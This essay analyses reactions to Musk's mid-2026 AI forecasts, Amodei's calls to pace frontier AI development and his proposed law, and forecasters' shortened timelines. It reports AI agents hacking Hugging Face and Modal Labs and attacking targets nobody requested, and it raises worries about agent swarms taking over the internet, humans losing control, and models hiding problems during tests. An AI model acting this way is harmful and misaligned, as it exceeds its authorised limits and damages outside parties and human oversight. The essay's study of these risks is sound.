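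The Israeli business newspaper Globes portrayed Musk on 1 August as full of contradictions. It pointed out that he thinks money will lose its value but is launching an app for transferring it, and that he warns of an AI takeover while accelerating AI's development. The first contradiction is weaker than it looks, because Musk told Minton Beddoes that people would need money until 2036, so the app would be useful for ten years. The second is real, and his only answer is that AI would advance with or without him.

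Molano watched the whole interview before writing his column for Mexico's El Financiero on 5 August. He found parts of it outright mad, but not all of it, and called Musk brilliant and "a Napoleon of our time". He had already praised Minton Beddoes on X and said he was worried about Musk's mental health. People replied that The Economist was a rag, that its editor was a disgrace and that Musk was right about everything. These replies are weak evidence of wider opinion, because they came from people who chose to answer one post on a network that Musk owns.

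The investor Vinod Khosla also engaged with the forecasts, accepting the one about money on condition that politics allowed the abundance to spread.

### Whether opinion of Musk decided opinion of his forecasts

Some critics apparently let their opinion of Musk affect how they judged his predictions. Gizmodo wrote that his answers about his companies' future didn't stand up to scrutiny, but the only claim about that future it disputed in any detail was that shop tomatoes are better than home-grown ones. The New Republic mentions his forecast of abundance near the end of its essay and suggests, based on his rhetoric about race, that he wants it only for a select few. That may be a good reason to keep him from deciding who gets what, but it doesn't affect whether robots can produce the abundance. The people who told Molano that Musk was right about everything made the opposite mistake.

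The Economist's editors, Il Foglio and Banai had strong reservations about Musk's politics or public conduct but still weighed his predictions. Their main objections were about ownership, responsibility and the years of transition. Those objections would apply equally if Amodei or Hassabis had made the same forecasts.

Polls suggest that Americans' opinions of Musk don't determine their opinions of AI either. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center found that about three-quarters of Republicans but only about one in eight Democrats viewed him favourably. Yet when Pew asked that June about the growing use of AI in daily life, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited.

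These surveys predate the interview by more than a year, and Pew did not ask about Musk's forecasts. They do show that his cheerfulness was unusual, since only 10% of Americans said they were more excited than concerned.

The ten-minute clip *Elon Musk on AI*, which leaves out the political quarrel, had 255,866 views when CEOInterviews.AI recorded the number, or about one for every thousand of Musk's followers. This figure adds little to the evidence on public reaction because it doesn't show how many viewers believed him.

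## August to December 2026: Musk backs a slowdown and forecasters shorten their timelines

On 28 July, five days after The Economist released the interview, people who build AI asked for a way to restrain it in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Musk had said he could not see a way to do this. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, all from companies that build frontier models. The next day, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gave a higher count, and SmarterX later counted more than 1,300.

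The signatories wanted the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI also endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes the endorsement, in which the company expected that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

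The attack on Hugging Face had frightened people in the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused model training because of it. The prisoner's dilemma in the title is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. OpenAI's pause shows that a company will sometimes stop anyway if it is scared enough, though it loses much less ground in a short pause than in a long one.

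In August, the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on the All-In podcast, and Amodei answered with a long post on X defending the company's views on regulation and risk. The podcast's co-host David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the US state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

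### "Dario is right"

On 12 September Amodei (2026) went further than the employees had, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve ..." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

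His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, roughly like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
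3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman wrote on X that he agreed. Musk posted only "Dario is right," according to the Yahoo News report *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) describes this as support for a slowdown. That is a fair reading, since slowing down is the essay's main point and Musk expressed no reservations. But he didn't say which of the three steps he supported, and the post didn't commit his own company to anything.

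The post is partly consistent with what Musk had told Minton Beddoes in July. He had said that he couldn't stop AI himself, and Amodei was not asking any one person to do so. He had also said that people with a stop button probably shouldn't press it, and Amodei agreed, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Musk's support for a slowdown is much harder to reconcile with his remark that he saw no way to stop AI's momentum, or with his advice to enjoy the ride. Calling for a slower pace makes little sense unless somebody can set it. The best reading is that Musk still thought AI would arrive but now publicly accepted that companies and governments could influence when. This was closer to what he had told Katie Miller in December 2025, that he would slow AI down if he could, than to his mood in July.

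Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, had given up on the idea by July 2026, and returned to a milder version of it two months later. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Trying to make them safe, he wrote, was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He considers today's models extremely useful for such research and thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

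Amodei's evaluators would also do a different job from the competitors in Musk's testing plan. Musk wanted rivals to test a finished model through an API for a week or two. The evaluators would work inside the company and could examine how it trained a model, which might reveal a problem that the model hides during tests. Three days after his post, at the All-In Summit, Musk was still recommending his own plan. A company could adopt both plans, but to really accept Amodei's, it would have to give evaluators that inside access.

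Musk's business interests give him reasons both to oppose and to support a slowdown, and neither explains his three-word statement very well. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), which cites Anthropic's filings and notes that Musk has publicly criticised its chatbot, Claude. That would be about eight years of payments at the earlier contract's rate of $1.25 billion a month, so Musk has no obvious reason to want Anthropic to do less. But he also makes a rival model, and in July he considered Anthropic the leader, so a slowdown among the leaders could help him catch up.

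Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His opposition was a serious obstacle to Amodei's second and third steps, which need government. But in a footnote to his next essay, Amodei praised the White House for agreeing that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also wrote that a later White House accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

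### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Musk made nearly the same two claims in July, but Amodei draws the opposite lesson from them. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. Musk's old figure of 10 to 20% encourages people to think of the odds as fixed, as does the image of a rocket passenger who can only hope.

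The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describe its main parts.

| Proposal | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the dangers whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
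| Outside testing | Submit models to government testers or licensed firms; the government could block a release, internal use or training itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Hold back training or deployment above set levels of ability until safety and security have kept up |

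Under Musk's plan, government could only limit a release, which would be too late to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The power to block training and internal use closes that gap. Amodei also wanted a defined procedure for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones of the kind Anthropic felt it had faced over Fable in June.

The waiting period is the newest idea. A company could still use its older models for research during the wait, so it would lose less time than the length of the wait suggests. If the new model makes research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days delays the company by

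w × (1 − 1/k)

days. This formula is not Amodei's, but it shows how his rule would work.

| Length of wait | Delay if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Delay if it makes research 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 9 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days |

The wait therefore slows a company more as the danger grows. While each model speeds up research only a little, the wait sets the company back only slightly. If self-improvement took off, each wait would set it back by almost the full waiting period. A 90-day rule would allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year and a 60-day rule about six, however capable the models became.

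In ordinary conditions, though, the rule slows companies very little. Suppose a company makes two big advances a year, each of which speeds up research by half. A 90-day wait then delays it by 60 days a year, so it would take about six years to gain one of the extra years that Amodei wanted. Most of the slowing would have to come from his fifth proposal, which is also the vaguest. A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none "significantly" more capable than the last.

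Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version of the rule on its own. It will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model do research that makes later models more capable, though the model may do safety work during that time. According to Parekh, Anthropic has also made bigger sacrifices. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. These measures are much better evidence of willingness to slow down than a post on X, though Amodei called them experiments and made no permanent commitment to them.

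Musk does not appear to have responded publicly to the November essay. His September endorsement came before Amodei asked for a law with a speed limit, so it can't be taken as a response to that proposal.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that Sacks had accused the November plan of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) similarly asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the rules had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

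The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford evaluators, testing and lawyers more easily than a challenger can, and Anthropic was already doing some of what it wanted the law to require of others. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out, which suggests investors didn't expect the plan to hurt the company, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

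But the details don't fit the charge well. Small companies far from the frontier would be exempt. The waiting period would apply to whoever has just built the most capable model, which has often been Anthropic, and at 60 to 90 days it would be at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has accepted voluntarily. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." A stronger worry is that companies in second or third place might be close enough to the frontier to face the rules but not rich enough to comply easily. Congress could address that through the thresholds it sets, and it shouldn't let Anthropic write them.

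The other common objection is that China would catch up, and Amodei takes it seriously. He wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He therefore wants to combine the speed limit with tighter controls on chips, a ban on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and better protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. If those measures failed, a long slowdown would use up America's lead.

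Congress and Trump will decide whether any of this becomes law. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected Trump to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### Forecasters bring their dates forward

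While Amodei was arguing for more time, some forecasters shortened their timelines. In August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had barely changed its dates (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). On 10 November it moved them much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle says that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all".

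Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times (one way to get this figure is 2^0.8). That speed-up put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many people had considered wildly fast.

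This is a lot to rest on one estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of 1.2 times at the bottom of that range and 2.4 times at the top. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the conclusion. The direction of the change is more convincing than the exact date, because the same people looked for this kind of acceleration in August and found much weaker signs of it.

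Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'*, a November Nextgov/FCW report. The two groups probably drew on much of the same news, so their forecasts are not independent evidence.

All these dates fall before Musk's for AI exceeding the sum of human intelligence, but they refer to different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
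|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project: beyond top experts | AI beats the best experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Musk, July 2026 | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | About mid-2031 |

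The first of these forecasts covers a single profession. An AI could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still be unable to run a hospital. But the forecast is about replacing a whole team, so it resembles the collective reading of Musk's forecast, with one company's research staff in place of humanity. It is also hard to check, because no company will ever have to choose between the two teams, and none is likely to announce which it would keep.

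The second forecast is closest to the task reading, that people will do nothing better than AI. If it came true before 2028, AI would reach that point, or come very close to it, more than three years before Musk's date. But beating each expert at their own job is easier than beating eight billion people working together, which the collective reading of Musk's word "sum" requires. None of this gives much support to the processing reading, because even if better research gets more out of each chip, manufacturers still have to make enough chips to match all human brains.

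The forecasts make Musk look less extreme than he did in July. At Davos he had said that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2027 at the latest, and a group that publishes its models and corrects them now thinks something similar is about as likely as not. But its members assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Amodei was asking for such a slowdown, and Musk had said he was right.

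### What Musk said in October and December

Musk spoke at length about AI again with Walter Isaacson, his biographer, on a new podcast called The Builders, released on 20 October. AGI 2050's *当AI比人类聪明百万倍* (2026), on Huxiu, translates selected exchanges into Chinese. It is a fair guide to his arguments, but the translator has made his wording much more formal.

Isaacson asked why he had gone from calling for a pause to building AI himself. In the Chinese version, Musk replies that the danger to humanity still exists and that he has never denied it. He says that no individual can halt the global race, so he can either watch or take part, and by taking part he may be able to steer it. He had used the same argument on the Moonshots podcast. The argument is narrower than what he told Minton Beddoes, since it leaves open whether governments acting together could halt the race.

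Musk still did not expect humans to stay in charge. He said it was unrealistic to insist that they must control machines a million times cleverer than they are. He again compared humans to chimpanzees, this time in a nature reserve. He thought a superintelligence would keep its distance and observe people without bothering to rule them. This comparison is gentler than the one he made in July, but people still decide where nature reserves are and what happens to the land around them.

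According to AGI 2050, Musk thinks text-only AI could raise world output by just 20 to 30%, or about $30 trillion. By his account, humanoid robots would have to supply nearly all of the 1,000% rise he had used as an illustration in July. His estimate for text-only AI is close to the roughly 20% that Acemoglu's method gives on very generous assumptions. Musk and his sceptics may therefore disagree more about robots, where Tesla is behind schedule, than about chatbots.

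Musk also raised a worry he had not mentioned to Minton Beddoes, that a superintelligence might absorb the idea of destroying humanity if its training texts are full of stories in which intelligent machines do so. He wants people to write more hopeful stories. Developers do train models on human writing, and the stories plausibly matter. But the concern is odd for someone who thinks it most important that AI seek the truth, because a truth-seeking AI would also need to know about the dangers.

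By December Musk had told the podcaster Tim Pool that only robots would save the United States, Welch (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'*. His argument comes from his worry about government debt. In February he had said that America was certain to go bankrupt without AI and robots, and he told Isaacson that politicians would never cut spending enough because every wasteful programme has powerful supporters.

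"Total societal collapse" is much worse than bankruptcy, and "only" is wrong because America could also raise taxes, cut spending or let inflation erode the debt. All of these would hurt, but Japan's government has owed more than twice the country's annual output for years without society collapsing. The claim is also hard to reconcile with "Dario is right", because if only robots can save America from ruin, every delay is dangerous. Musk could reasonably answer that a wait of 60 or 90 days hardly matters to a debt that has built up over decades.

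| What Musk said in July | What he said afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years | In October, AI could become a million times cleverer than people | Bigger claim, with no date in the October summary |
| Humans are unlikely to be in charge in ten years | In October, they cannot expect to keep control | Repeated without the ten years |
| He sees no way to stop AI's momentum | "Dario is right" in September; no individual can stop it, in October | Qualified |
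| Enjoy the ride | Take part and try to steer | Changed, back to an older line |
| The risk is "not zero" | The risk remains | Repeated |
| AI should be curious and seek the truth | The same, again with HAL as the warning | Repeated |
| Rival companies should test each other's models | The same at the All-In Summit | Repeated |
| Robots will bring abundance | Robots will supply most of the growth, and only they can prevent collapse | Strengthened |
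| Money won't matter in 2036 | Currencies will lose their role, and power, mass and energy will measure value | Repeated without the year |
| Governments should send out checks, and prices will fall | Absent from the October summary | Apparently dropped, at least as a main point |

Musk kept nearly all of the ideas but left out most of the dates. The October text is a selection, so he may have given Isaacson dates that the translator cut. But in December he was still aiming to make a useful Optimus robot at scale in late 2027, long before 2031 or 2036.
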